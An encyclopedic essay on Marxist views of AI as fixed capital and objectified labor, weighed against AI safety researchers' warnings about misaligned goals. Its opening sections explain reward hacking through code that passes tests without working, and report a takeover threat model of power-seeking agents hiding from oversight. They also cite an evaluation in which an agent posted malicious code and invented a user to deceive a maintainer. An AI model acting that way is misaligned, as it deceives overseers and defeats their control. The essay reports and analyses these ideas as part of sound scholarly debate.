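# Marxist accounts of AI as fixed capital and objectified labor, and the denial of machine agency

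## The dispute and the concepts it needs

Marxist writers on technology describe a machine as a product of past human work, which its owner uses as capital. The idea goes back to Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and critic of political economy, and many Marxists now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). On their account, an AI system is an unusually elaborate machine. People wrote the text and code that went into it, other people labeled the data and built the data centers, and a company owns the system and runs it for profit.

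Many of these writers also hold the instrument view, that an AI system has no purposes except those of its makers, owners or users, or of capital. If this view is right, talk of a machine's will hides the people whose will the machine carries out, and people who fear a "rogue" AI mistake the power of capital for the machine's own power.

Many AI safety researchers, by contrast, think an advanced AI system may come to pursue goals that nobody intended, neither the company that trained it nor the customer who pays for it. They call such a system misaligned. They trace the danger to how developers train AI, so they think it could arise even if the owners mean well.

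The two camps disagree about less than they appear to. One can believe that companies own AI, profit from it and use it to avoid responsibility, and also believe that it may pursue goals those companies did not choose. These beliefs conflict only if the instrument view is taken strictly, as ruling out any purpose that does not belong to some person or to capital.

### How developers make a language model

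Most of the argument now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers begin by collecting an enormous amount of text and training the model to predict which fragment of text comes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible fragment. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that came next, the training program records an error of −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Nobody programs in the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry, but the model learns much of both because they improve its predictions.

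At this point the model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further using rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers. Developers train a second program to predict these ratings, then adjust the model toward answers with high predicted ratings. When a computer can check the work, such as by running tests on code, an automatic grader can supply the score. Both methods raise the expected reward, the average score of the answers the model tends to give.

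The score stands in for what the developers want, but a model can score well without doing what they want. Suppose they want working software and reward the model when its code passes ten tests. The model gets the reward if it writes working software, but also if it writes code that recognizes those ten tests and returns the right answers. In both cases, the training program strengthens whatever produced the score.

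Finally, the company may deploy the model as an agent. An ordinary program sends the model a task, and the model writes commands, such as to search the web, run a file or send a message. The program carries out these commands, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step. This loop can run for hours, on computers that other people use.

### The warning of November 2026

In Toronto on 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and once led alignment research at OpenAI, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This was one of the starkest public statements of the safety researchers' claim. He was speaking on the first of three evenings announced in *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026), with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as host. According to the transcription in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover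 as a situation with "AI systems pursuing goals, and those systems call the shots", in which anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

In his September statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) noted that developers train agents by reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can". He argued that this could lead agents to pursue goals that merely correlate with reward. A capable agent with the wrong goal might then seek power and resources and try to keep humans from noticing or interfering, because these help with many goals. Researchers had long treated this as a theoretical possibility, but Christiano thought recent incidents suggested it was more than that.

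At the lectures he and Hinton applied the point to RLHF. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that they called the method a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because rewarding a high score does not teach the system to help anyone. In Hinton's words, answers that people like are "not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Christiano's example was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, which in a British government safety evaluation posted malicious code and then invented a second user to win over the code's human maintainer. Both camps can cite the case, because by his account the agent used deception to get around a human obstacle, but people had set the challenge it was trying to meet.

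Christiano's probabilities have changed considerably. In September he put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and called these figures subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them. By mid-November he was telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the lecture he had put the risk at roughly even odds within three years if development goes as fast as possible. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI, complain that such numbers give speculation an air of objectivity. The complaint is fair, but the argument about training does not depend on the numbers. It requires only that reward and intention can diverge and that a capable system may follow the reward.

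### Labor, value and capital

The Marxist reply distinguishes living labor from objectified labor. Living labor is work that someone is doing now. Objectified labor, which Marx also called dead labor, is past work embodied in a product. A woman rating chatbot answers performs living labor. Once the developers have adjusted the model to her ratings, its weights embody her work, along with a trace of the work of everyone whose writing the developers collected. The company owns the model, and she may never see it again.

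For Marx, a commodity's value is the socially necessary labor time it represents, meaning the time its production takes with average skill and the usual equipment. He distinguishes value from both usefulness and price. If weavers normally need ten hours for a length of cloth, a slow weaver who takes twenty does not produce twice the value. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx held that the laborer "adds fresh value" while the value of the cotton and the spindle merely reappears in the yarn. On this theory, a machine transfers value to the product but creates none, although Harry Cleaver's commentary *Machinery and Modern Industry* calls even the talk of "transference" misleading.

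Capital is value that its owner lays out to get back more. The owner starts with money, buys materials, machines and people's capacity to work, and sells the product for a larger sum. Whether a thing is capital therefore depends on its role in this process. A graphics chip is capital when a company runs it in a data center with paid staff and sells the output, but not when a teenager plays games on it.

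Machines are fixed capital, the means of production that last through many rounds of production and gradually pass on their value to what they produce. Marx pointed out in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, that machines pass on value only while in use. An idle machine loses its usefulness and its owner recovers nothing, so owners of large machinery are under pressure to keep production going. The owner of a data center faces this pressure today, because its expensive chips will be out of date in a few years.

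This can easily lead to the idea that machines rule people. Marx (1993) wrote in the *Grundrisse* that, in machinery, objectified labor "materially confronts living labour as a ruling power". A factory weaver, for example, must keep up with a power loom that the owner bought to set the pace of work. The loom dominates the weaver without wanting anything. Elsewhere in the *Grundrisse*, Marx wrote similarly that in money a relation between individuals appears "as a metal, a stone". He later called this way of seeing social relations as powers that belong to things commodity fetishism.

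This argument is a serious one when applied to AI. People chose the reward and decided to release the agent before anyone understood it well, and a slower firm would have lost ground to competitors. Saying that "the AI" did the harm blames a product for the results of those decisions. Bareis and colleagues support part of this argument without the Marxist vocabulary. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, investment, institutions or politics on which AI depends. The papers mostly treated AI as a stand-alone "autonomous" agent whose abilities simply keep growing. One exception, by Leggett, compared AI beyond human control to the capitalist economy and argued that a "corporate market machine" already manipulates people better than any human could.

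The review is good evidence of a blind spot but weaker evidence against the danger. Its search dates from September 2024, so it misses the agents and incidents that Christiano had in mind two years later. A paper may also ignore who owns a system and still be right about how the system behaves. Some safety researchers leave the owners out on purpose. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) called the non-technical side of the problem crucially important but confined himself to the technical side.

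Christiano often discusses competition. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his view that the thought "if I don't do this, someone else will" could produce a race to the bottom among developers. A Marxist could accept that claim, but Christiano adds that the race may end with a system that none of the developers controls. He also warned that, if a government tried to shut such a system down, a person on the street might not be able to tell a problem caused by AI from one caused by a government or a company abusing AI. People may then blame a machine for what its owners did, as Marxists fear, but they may also assume that the owners planned something they did not.

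A cruder suspicion is that the warning serves the company. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, asks why someone who believes this sits on OpenAI's board. Christiano's stated answer is that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. His advice would also work against the company's interests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", since their security is too weak to prevent theft. In any case, knowing his motives would not tell us what reinforcement learning does to a model.

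### Four senses of machine agency

"Agency" means a power to act, and writers on AI use the word for at least four different powers. The example of a chess program is enough to show how they differ.

A program's move in a board game changes the position and may cause a human opponent to resign. Every machine has agency in the sense that it has effects, and so does a falling rock, which is why some writers would rather not call this agency.

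A chess program also pursues a goal. It selects moves by how they affect the outcome, and when the opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. A thermostat pursues a goal only in a minimal sense. It turns on the heating when the room falls below the set temperature, but if someone leaves a window open, it can only keep heating. In both cases a person supplied the goal, so we need a separate test for whether something that pursues a goal has a goal of its own.

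A chess program can beat people whether or not it thinks. Some people use "thinking" to mean the ability to solve problems, while others mean understanding or conscious experience. Most would say the program does not think in these stricter senses.

In Marx's theory, creating value differs from the other concepts because it depends on a social position, that of someone who sells their capacity to work, rather than on ability. Even a bored worker who packs boxed copies of the program for a wage creates value, while the program creates none, however well it plays.

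Much of the dispute depends on unstated shifts from one of these senses to another. Bareis and colleagues find such shifts in the safety literature. They describe papers that treat machine victories at chess or Go as a measure of AI's powers in general, and others that define a dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, often without showing how a machine could acquire either. Marxist arguments can shift in the other direction. The chess program shows that a machine can have aims even though it creates no value. Nor will a machine necessarily do what people want because they gave it its goal, since developers give a model a score, and the model can raise that score in ways they would hate.

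Christiano's definition of a takeover uses only the first two senses. It covers systems that pursue goals and have effects no one can stop, whether or not they are conscious or create value. To answer him, a defender of the instrument view would have to show either that training cannot produce a goal nobody intended or that such a goal still belongs, in a meaningful sense, to the owners or to capital.

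## Marx's notebooks of 1857–58: the machine and the general intellect

Marxists who write about machines keep returning to a few pages that Marx drafted in February 1858 and never published. These pages, known as the "Fragment on Machines", run from the end of the sixth notebook of the *Grundrisse* into the seventh. Renato Solmi coined the title for a 1964 Italian translation, as Spence (2019) points out in *Marx against Marx*. A Moscow publisher first printed the notebooks in 1939–41, more than seventy years after *Capital*, and the first complete English translation appeared in 1973.

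Marx wrote these pages for himself and in a hurry. An international economic crisis had broken out in 1857, and he expected revolution to follow. Heinrich (2013) writes in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’* that Marx feared his book would come too late to help. Marx told his friend Friedrich Engels that the manuscript was "a real hotchpotch". The Fragment is therefore poor evidence of his settled views. He was trying out ideas, some of which he later dropped, and he had no reason to make his metaphors consistent.

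### From the tool to the automatic system

Marx starts with a worker using a tool. A carpenter's plane does nothing until the carpenter picks it up, and how well it cuts depends on his skill. In Marx's terms, the worker animates the instrument and makes it his organ. A machine reverses this relation. The self-acting mule, for example, spun cotton without a spinner working it by hand, so the people beside it mostly watched for broken threads. Marx writes that the worker now only passes the machine's action on to the raw material, "supervises it and guards against interruptions".

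The last stage is an automatic system, in which one source of power drives many connected machines. Marx calls this system an automaton with mechanical and intellectual organs, and he calls the workers its "conscious linkages". He took this description from Andrew Ure, a Glasgow professor and admirer of the factories, whose definition of a factory he had copied out a few pages earlier. In Ure's English, which History of Information reproduces, the factory is "a vast automaton" whose organs are all subordinate to "a self-regulated moving force". The English edition of Marx's notebooks has a force "which moves itself" instead, and this sounds more independent. Ure's wording fits an ordinary steam engine with a governor, a device that lets in less steam as the engine speeds up. Such an engine pursues a goal only in the minimal way that a thermostat does.

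Ure thought machinery was a blessing to workers because it spared them exhausting effort, but he was also frank about how it benefited owners. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), he wrote that skilled men tend to be "self-willed and intractable", so the manufacturer should reduce their task to "vigilance and dexterity", which the young learn quickly. The owner of a factory near Stockport reckoned that self-acting mules would save him £50 a week by replacing nearly forty male spinners, each paid about 25 shillings a week. Marx accepted Ure's description of machinery but disagreed that it was a blessing to workers. He argued that it makes work less independent and interesting, and that an owner uses it only to the extent that it makes workers spend more of their time working for him.

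Marx traces most machines to the division of labor, in which owners split a craft into ever simpler operations until "a mechanism can step into" the workers' places. He grants that some machines come straight from the scientific study of mechanical and chemical laws, but only once industry is advanced and invention has become a business.

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli traces this idea to the English mathematician Charles Babbage, whose work Marx had already used in a book of 1847. In *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (2019), Pasquinelli calls it a "labour theory of the machine" because it holds that the design of a new machine copies an earlier arrangement of workers. Babbage described *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) as a consequence of the calculating engine whose construction he had been supervising, and he thought that owners could divide mental labor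 just as they divided manual labor. His model was a French project to compute mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of people who knew little mathematics did the additions and subtractions, which were simple enough for an engine to do.

Babbage also saw why dividing the work saved money even without an engine. An owner who splits up the work can buy exactly the skill each part needs, and doesn't have to pay a mathematician to do addition. Marx used this second point only in *Capital*.

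### The machine's soul and the human brain

When the worker used a tool, the skill was his. Marx writes that the machine "possesses skill and strength in place of the worker" and has replaced him as the virtuoso. Out of context, his description sounds like that of a living thing, since he gives the machine "a soul of its own in the mechanical laws acting through it" and says it consumes coal and oil as the worker consumes food.

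Marx gives the machine a soul, but he places it in the laws of mechanics, which also act through a falling rock. In the same passage he calls the machine's limbs "inanimate" and says that science compels them, "by their construction, to act purposefully". So he grants the machine large effects, since its movement regulates the worker's "and not the opposite". He also grants it purposeful action, though the purpose comes from how people built it. He does not grant it thought or awareness, because the workers are the only conscious parts of the system.

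Marx also denies that the machine creates value. He was arguing against Lord Lauderdale, a Scottish economist who held that capital earns a profit by doing work in place of people. Marx answered that, apart from the past labor it contains, a machine helps its owner only by extracting more surplus labor, the work that workers do beyond what their own upkeep requires.

A few pages later, at the start of the seventh notebook, Marx describes machines as human organs rather than as a virtuoso with a soul. "Nature builds no machines", he writes. Locomotives, telegraphs and self-acting mules are "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand", and organs of the human will over nature. The knowledge in the machine is human knowledge, and an organ normally has no aims apart from those of the body it belongs to.

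The two passages are more consistent than they first seem, because Marx compares the machine with the individual worker in the first and with humanity as a whole in the second. The worker has become a "conscious organ" of the machinery, while the machinery is an organ of humanity. A spinner can face the self-acting mule as an alien power, even though it embodies what her society knows, because somebody else owns it. Marx lists the mule among the organs of "the human will", but that will may have little to do with most humans. In Ure's example near Stockport, it was the will of a factory owner who wanted to get rid of forty spinners.

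Marx thinks the worker's subordination to the machine is real, but that the nature of the machine does not explain it. Shortly before the Fragment, he makes fun of the economist David Ricardo for distinguishing fixed from circulating capital by how fast a thing perishes. On that definition, he says, a coffee pot would be fixed capital and coffee circulating capital. He already calls such reasoning "fetishism". For Marx, a machine dominates the worker only as fixed capital, and it is fixed capital only because the worker faces it as a wage worker. He adds that machinery would still be useful if it ceased to be capital, and that capitalism need not be the best social arrangement for using it.

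Defenders of the instrument view can draw on both passages, since in one Marx locates the machine's purpose in its construction and in the other he assigns the will to human beings. But he gives no argument that a machine must keep to its makers' purpose. He hardly needed one in 1858, when a competent engineer could explain why each part of a spinning mule moved. Marx complains that the science in the machine "does not exist in the worker's consciousness", which suggests that it exists in someone else's. This is much less true of a language model, whose developers may not know what rules it has learned. Marx's account of where machines come from may still apply to such a model without helping us predict what the model will do.

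### Knowledge turned against labor

For Marx, the decisive change is that machinery absorbs society's knowledge. He writes that the "general productive forces of the social brain" pass into capital and then look like a property of fixed capital. The owner pays for the machine but gets the general progress of knowledge "free of charge".

Others had made part of this argument a generation earlier. William Thompson (1775–1833) was an Irish landowner and economist whom Gomes (2019) counts among the greatest socialists before Marx. In an 1824 book on the distribution of wealth, he described how the man of knowledge and the laborer had drifted apart. He wrote that knowledge ought to have served labor but had "almost everywhere arrayed itself against labour" and become an instrument that others could detach from labor and turn against it. Thompson thought factories kept workers ignorant and turned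 them into "drilled automata", but he did not think this was permanent, because knowledge, unlike wealth, multiplies as people share it.

A manager who knows more than his workers can use that knowledge against them without any machine. Marx added an account of how such knowledge is built into machines. It then controls the worker through the speed and sequence of the machine's movements, and she cannot argue with these as she might with a foreman.

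Thomas Hodgskin, a founder of the London Mechanics' Institute, which taught science to working people, was more optimistic about knowledge. In *Popular Political Economy* (1827), he complained that economists mostly overlooked mental labor, and he argued that knowledge grows by laws "quite dissimilar to" those that govern capital. He thought that knowledge would increase as population did, and that people of all kinds did both mental and bodily work. He saw fixed capital as the stored skill of past workers.

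Against Lauderdale, Marx cites an earlier pamphlet by Hodgskin, *Labour Defended* (1825). Hodgskin argues there that the man who builds a road may share in the profits of the man who uses it, but the road itself cannot. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine earns its owner's profit. It does not carry over to the question of whether a machine can act, because a road does nothing while people travel on it.

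Marx uses the phrase "general intellect" once in the Fragment, in English within the German text. He writes that the growth of fixed capital shows how far "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production" and how far the conditions of social life have come "under the control of the general intellect".

Scholars have proposed several origins for the phrase "general intellect", including Aristotle's active intellect and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's general will. Pasquinelli looks for its origin in Britain, where Marx was living. In the 1820s British reformers campaigned for popular education under the slogan "March of Intellect", and in 1828 *The London Magazine* announced that "the general intellect of the country" had greatly progressed. That year the cartoonist William Heath mocked the campaign by drawing a giant automaton, with a steam engine for a belly and a head made of books,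 sweeping away clerks and clergymen.

Thompson also used the phrase, writing that keeping women from the knowledge men possessed stunted the general intellect of the whole community. He called for equal civil and political rights. Pasquinelli concludes that Marx took the idea from Thompson's book. He may be right, but the evidence is indirect. Marx does not name Thompson in the Fragment, so Pasquinelli relies on a footnote in *Capital* and on similarities in the two men's wording. The phrase might have reached Marx by many routes, since a London magazine could print it without explanation.

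In all these uses, the intellect belongs to people. Thompson and the magazine meant the mental level of a population, which schooling could raise. Marx meant knowledge that a society holds in common and builds into its equipment. Spence argues that even this reading overstates the phrase's importance, since every society has some body of general knowledge, and what is new in Marx's account is fixed capital that can absorb it. The wording supports Spence, because Marx presents the growth of machinery as a measure of how far social knowledge has been put to work and says nothing there about a machine that itself knows things.

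### The forecast about labor time

Marx then predicts that as industry develops, output will depend less on how many hours people work and more on science and the forces it sets in motion. The worker "steps to the side of the production process" and becomes its "watchman and regulator". Ure had also expected workers to end up as overlookers of machines, but Marx thought the change would undermine the factory owner. He called capital a "moving contradiction" because it keeps reducing the labor time that production needs while still measuring wealth by labor time. Eventually, he argued, labor time must cease to be the measure of wealth, and "production based on exchange value breaks down".

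People would then measure wealth in free time. Marx quotes an 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly wealthy when its working day is six hours instead of twelve. Machines would not intend this change, and capital would bring it about only "despite itself", by creating spare time that it then tries to turn back into work for profit. The mass of workers would have to take possession of their own surplus labor.

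Heinrich divides the prediction into four steps and objects to each. The first is Marx's assumption that direct human labor will go on disappearing from production. Heinrich objects that owners do not automate everything they can. Suppose a machine costs £20,000 and wears out after making 10,000 pieces, so it adds £2 to the cost of each. If it saves an hour's work per piece and the hourly wage is £1.50, the owner will keep the worker.

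Marx next infers that labor is no longer the great source of wealth. If wealth means useful goods, labor was never the only great source, since fertile soil and good tools contribute too. If it means value, the past labor in the machine counts along with the labor of the person tending it. Heinrich rejects the third step, that labor time stops measuring value, for the same reason. Finally, Marx gives no reason why capitalism should collapse merely because value has become hard to measure.

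The objections about value will persuade only readers who accept Marx's later theory of value, but those about the cost of machines and the collapse do not depend on it and are enough to defeat the prediction as Marx argued for it. Heinrich thinks Marx missed the weakness because he already expected the crisis of 1857 to bring capitalism down. The crisis soon ended, and capitalist production came out stronger.

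Spence finds it odd that Marx's newspaper articles from the months when he wrote the Fragment explained the crisis by trade, money and debt, and didn't mention labor time losing its role as a measure. Spence therefore reads the Fragment as a private thought experiment in which Marx took the idea of fixed capital to its limit and set most other things aside.

Marx did not repeat the prediction in this form in *Capital*. There he treats the supposed contradiction as an old riddle about why owners who care only about exchange value keep making their goods cheaper. As Heinrich explains, owners care about the surplus value in the goods, and the methods that cheapen the goods also increase it. Marx continued to describe machinery as a power over the worker, but he no longer argued that its growth would by itself end production for exchange.

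## Capital, 1867: value transfer, fetishism and capital as a subject

Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, nine years after he drafted the Fragment. He worked out arguments in the book for two claims he had sketched in the notebooks: that machinery dominates workers and that it creates no value.

### How a machine passes on value

In Marx's account, a spinner adds new value and passes on old value in the same act. An hour of any work, such as joinery, would add an hour of new labor, but only spinning turns the cotton into yarn and transfers to it the value of the cotton and a little of the spindle's value. Marx calls the money an owner spends on machines and materials constant capital because its value only changes form. He calls the money spent on wages variable capital because workers can add more value than their wages cost.

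The whole machine is used in production, but its value passes to the product gradually as it wears out. Marx's example is a machine worth £1,000 that wears out in 1,000 days and so transfers £1 of value a day. Suppose, in terms of labor time, that a machine embodies 10,000 hours of labor and makes 100,000 units before it wears out. It adds 0.1 hour to each unit. If the materials for one unit embody 0.3 hour and the workers spend 0.2 hour on it, the unit has a value of 0.6 hour, of which only the workers' 0.2 hour is new value.

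A machine that took the same labor to build but made 200,000 units would add only 0.05 hours to each. So the more productive a machine is, the less value it adds to each thing it makes. Marx writes that, apart from wear, fuel and oil, machines work for nothing, like wind or flowing water.

In Marx's theory, a machine adds no value to its product by saving labor, even when it saves far more labor than it took to make. Using figures from an 1858 lecture, Marx calculates that spinning 366 pounds of cotton took 150 hours of work with self-acting mules and 27,000 hours with a spinning wheel. Once mules are the usual equipment, nobody needs 27,000 hours to spin that much cotton, so the yarn no longer has the value of that much labor. The mules produce more yarn in the same time, and each pound has less value. An owner who installs a new machine before his rivals do can still make exceptional profits,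 because he sells at a price that reflects the older methods. These profits disappear as the rivals catch up.

This reply is consistent, but it depends on how Marx defines value. He counts the hours a worker works, but only the hours it took to make a machine. A critic can ask why he treats them differently, since both can produce more than their upkeep requires. For Marx, value expresses how people who produce for one another divide up their labor, and machines are not among those people. This definition is a decision about what to count, and it would apply equally to a machine that could do everything a spinner can.

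Heinrich's point that owners automate only where a machine costs less than the wages it saves already appears in *Capital*. Marx reports that English owners ignored an American stone-breaking machine because the men who broke stones by hand earned so little that the machine would have raised costs.

### What happens when a cheaper model appears

A machine can also lose value without wearing out, if someone finds a cheaper way to build it or brings out a better one. Marx calls this "moral depreciation". The machine's value depends on the labor needed to replace it now, however much it originally took to build.

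Suppose the machine in the example has made 50,000 units, so that half its life and 5,000 hours of its value remain. A manufacturer then learns to build the same model with 4,000 hours of labor. A new machine adds 0.04 hour to each unit, and the old one can add no more, so it will pass on 2,000 hours over its remaining 50,000 units. Its owner has lost 3,000 hours' worth of value, although the machine runs as well as before.

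This risk gives owners a reason to use up their machines quickly. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for 7½ years passes on as much value as one that runs 8 hours a day for 15 years, but its owner recovers his money in half the time. Owners therefore have a motive to lengthen the working day, even though machinery could be used to shorten it. The pressure to work longer hours comes from competition with firms that may soon buy a cheaper machine, though to the worker it seems to come from the machine itself.

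### The factory as an automaton

Marx divides developed machinery into a motor that supplies the force, a transmission of shafts, wheels and belts that distributes it, and a working machine that applies tools to the material. Some writers called a device a tool if a person powered it and a machine if something else did. Marx points out that an ox-drawn plough would then be a machine, while a circular loom that weaves 96,000 picks (passes of the thread) a minute would be a mere tool when a laborer drove it by hand.

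He thought the industrial revolution began with the working machine, which took the tool out of the worker's hand. In 1735 John Wyatt introduced a spinning machine, powered by a donkey, as a way "to spin without fingers". Few people could spin two threads at once by hand, but the earliest spinning jennies had 12 to 18 spindles. The steam engine became important later, when owners had more working machines than muscle or water could conveniently drive.

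Marx again calls the factory an automaton, and also a "mechanical monster", when one engine drives the whole chain of machines. One of the newer devices he mentions lets it correct itself a little by stopping a power loom when its shuttle runs out of thread.

Marx had taken the image of the automaton from Ure. In *Capital* he points out that Ure also described the factory in an incompatible way, as workers of many ranks who skillfully tend a system of machines. In this second description, the workers are in charge. Marx says it fits any large-scale use of machinery, while the automaton is characteristic of its use by capital. The same engine and looms could therefore fit either description, depending on the social arrangement around them.

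Ownership explains only part of the subordination, and Marx does not quite claim that it explains all of it. He grants that large-scale work with machines needs common rules, and calls the owner's penal code of fines a caricature of them. In a mill that its workers owned, a spinner would still have to follow the movement of a running mule, but she and the others could decide how fast to run it, how long to work and what to do with the time they saved.

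Marx applies the same distinction to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. He says workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way capital used machinery instead of the machinery itself. Some economists treated any criticism of this use as hostility to machines, and Marx compares them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in Charles Dickens's *Oliver Twist*. In a speech Marx invents for him, Sikes admits to a jury that a salesman's throat has been cut, blames the knife, and asks whether they would deprive surgeons and diners of knives.

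Marx did not think all machines were as neutral as a knife, which can serve a surgeon or a murderer. He wrote that one could fill a history with inventions made since 1830 solely to give capital weapons against workers' revolts. The engineer James Nasmyth told an official commission that he had introduced self-acting tools because of the long strikes of 1851. The tools let him cut his workforce from 1,500 men to 750, and his profits rose considerably. An owner's purpose can thus shape a machine's design as well as its use, but in all these cases the purpose is still the owner's.

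### What commodity fetishism is

Marx uses the theory of commodity fetishism to explain why power over the worker, which comes from a social arrangement, looks like a power of things. A fetish, in the European usage of his time, was an object that its worshippers believed to have powers of its own. He begins with a wooden table, which is ordinary as something to eat at but as a commodity "stands on its head, and evolves out of its wooden brain grotesque ideas". Marx is joking about the craze for séances at which tables seemed to move by themselves. His point is that a table for sale appears to have the power to exchange for two chairs or a quantity of gold, and nothing in the wood explains that power.

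Fetishism in this sense concerns social powers such as value, not physical properties such as hardness. A diamond would scratch glass on a desert island, but it would have no exchange value there, and Marx remarks that no chemist has yet found exchange value in a diamond. He accuses the physiocrats, eighteenth-century French economists, of believing that rent grows out of the soil. Saying that soil grows wheat involves no fetishism, but soil yields rent only where someone owns the land and can charge others for using it.

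Fetishism, then, is specifically the mistake of treating a social relation as a physical property of a thing, as when someone says that a loom by its nature earns a profit. The theory doesn't dispute that things have physical powers, such as a loom's power to crush a hand. So anyone who calls the fear of rogue AI fetishism must show that the feared power is social.

Marx traces the illusion to production for exchange. A weaver and a baker who work independently do not agree in advance on how much cloth and bread people need. Each finds out at the market, from what the goods fetch. When they exchange goods, they treat their different kinds of work as equal. "We are not aware of this, nevertheless we do it", Marx writes. Their relation to each other then appears to them as a ratio between cloth and bread.

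Marx tests this explanation on cases without exchange. Robinson Crusoe records in a ledger how long each product took him, and sees nothing mysterious in it. A medieval serf knows that the days he works for his lord are days of his own labor. In a peasant family that makes its own food and clothing, and in an imagined community that plans its work in common, people can also see how their labor fits together. The serf's case shows that domination can exist without fetishism, because he may suffer more than a wage worker but still knows who is making him work.

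The domination that fetishism describes is real, although the belief that value belongs to objects by nature is false. The producers' own activity takes the form of movements of objects "which rule the producers instead of being ruled by them". Marx compares the discovery that value represents labor to the discovery that air consists of several gases, which left the atmosphere unchanged. A weaver may understand the theory and still go bankrupt when power looms bring down the price of cloth. Marx thought the appearance that value is natural to objects would end only when freely associated people controlled production by a common plan, so criticism alone could not remove it. The objects that rule the producers have no aim, since a fall in the price of cloth ruins the weaver without being directed at him.

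Marx reworked this part of the book after 1867. Pilling (1980), in *Marx's 'Capital', Philosophy and Political Economy*, notes that the first edition had no separate section on fetishism, though the concept was implicit. The Soviet economist Rubin argued that the theory is a general account of how people relate to one another in an economy of commodity producers. He was answering critics such as Rykachev, who in 1910 had dismissed it as a few superficial analogies. That criticism has some force against Marx's image of the dancing table, but the explanation of how independent producers come to depend on prices does not rely on that image.

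### Capital as an automatic subject

Marx describes capital as though it had an aim. He contrasts two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn and buys clothes with the proceeds, so the exchange runs from commodity to money to commodity (C–M–C) and ends when he has the clothes. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110, so his exchange runs from money to commodity to more money (M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM). Marx calls the increase, ΔM, surplus value, and here it is £10.

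The peasant trades only until he has the clothes he needs, but the merchant has no such limit. His £110 is a finite sum, like the £100 he started with, and he has the same reason to increase it. Value seems to pass from money into goods and back, growing each time. In the German text, Marx says that value turns into an *automatisches Subjekt*, an automatic subject. The English translation of 1887 weakened this to "an automatically active character", so many English readers never saw the phrase.

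Marx is partly being ironic. In the same passage he says value has acquired an "occult quality" of adding to itself and that it lays golden eggs. Later, in his chapter on the labor process, he explains where the increase comes from. A capitalist pays 24 shillings for cotton and the wear of his spindles, and 3 shillings for a spinner's day. Her daily food and other necessities take six hours of labor to produce, which the 3 shillings represent. She works twelve hours and adds 6 shillings of value, so the yarn is worth 30 shillings but cost the capitalist 27. The extra 3 shillings come from her unpaid work. Marx's irony is aimed at people who mistakenly think value increases by itself.

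The drive to accumulate is nevertheless real, and it works through people. Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will", but only insofar as the capitalist's motive is the endless increase of wealth. In his preface of July 1867, he says he treats individuals only as "personifications of economic categories" and would be the last to hold them responsible for the conditions that made them what they are. A mill owner, whether kind or cruel, must keep his costs near those of his competitors to stay in business.

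This drive can persist even when the law limits working hours. Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills to ten hours in 1847. Owners responded by running the machines faster and giving each worker more of them to mind. Mule spindles turned 5,000 times a minute in 1839 and 6,000 times by 1862. A member of Parliament reported in 1863 that one person now minded three looms alone, whereas one person with two helpers had formerly minded two. Marx attributes such changes to capital's tendency to make up for shorter hours by intensifying work.

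This resembles the chess program that looks for another attack when an opponent blocks the first. Capital, as Marx describes it, pursues a goal in that sense, and nobody gave it the goal. But it does no thinking apart from people. Each owner who ordered faster spindles knew what he was doing and why, though none chose the overall result.

Marx says that the factory automaton, "as capital, and because it is capital", has intelligence and will "in the person of the capitalist". If the owner gave his mill to a museum, the automaton would lose its will even though its machinery hadn't changed. Marx's claim is close to the instrument view, but it implies that people have less control than that view may suggest. The machine carries out the owner's purpose, but he has that purpose because of his position in a system he doesn't control.

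### The architect and the bee

Marx discusses human purpose in the chapter on the labor process. He grants that a bee builds its cells well enough to shame many architects, but even the worst architect differs from the bee because he "raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality". The laborer has the result in mind from the start and must keep his will and attention on it until he finishes. Since a bee may do better work than an architect, we cannot tell from a product's quality whether human labor made it.

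Marx describes tools and machines as things that a worker puts between himself and his material to direct his activity onto it. In a footnote he quotes the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel on the cunning of reason, which achieves its own intentions by letting objects act on one another according to their own nature. This helps explain how a machine can serve a purpose without having one of its own. A water mill grinds corn because water falls and stone is hard, and because the miller arranged them to make flour.

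Marx assumes that only humans can plan, but does not prove it. He says that he presupposes labor in an exclusively human form, and he takes it for granted that the bee imagines nothing. The passage also fits awkwardly with his description of the factory, where the intellectual side of production has passed from the workers to capital. A child who ties broken threads in a spinning mill need not have imagined the finished cloth, and the plan may be in the head of an engineer she has never met. She still creates value on Marx's theory, so having the whole plan in mind cannot be what makes labor create value.

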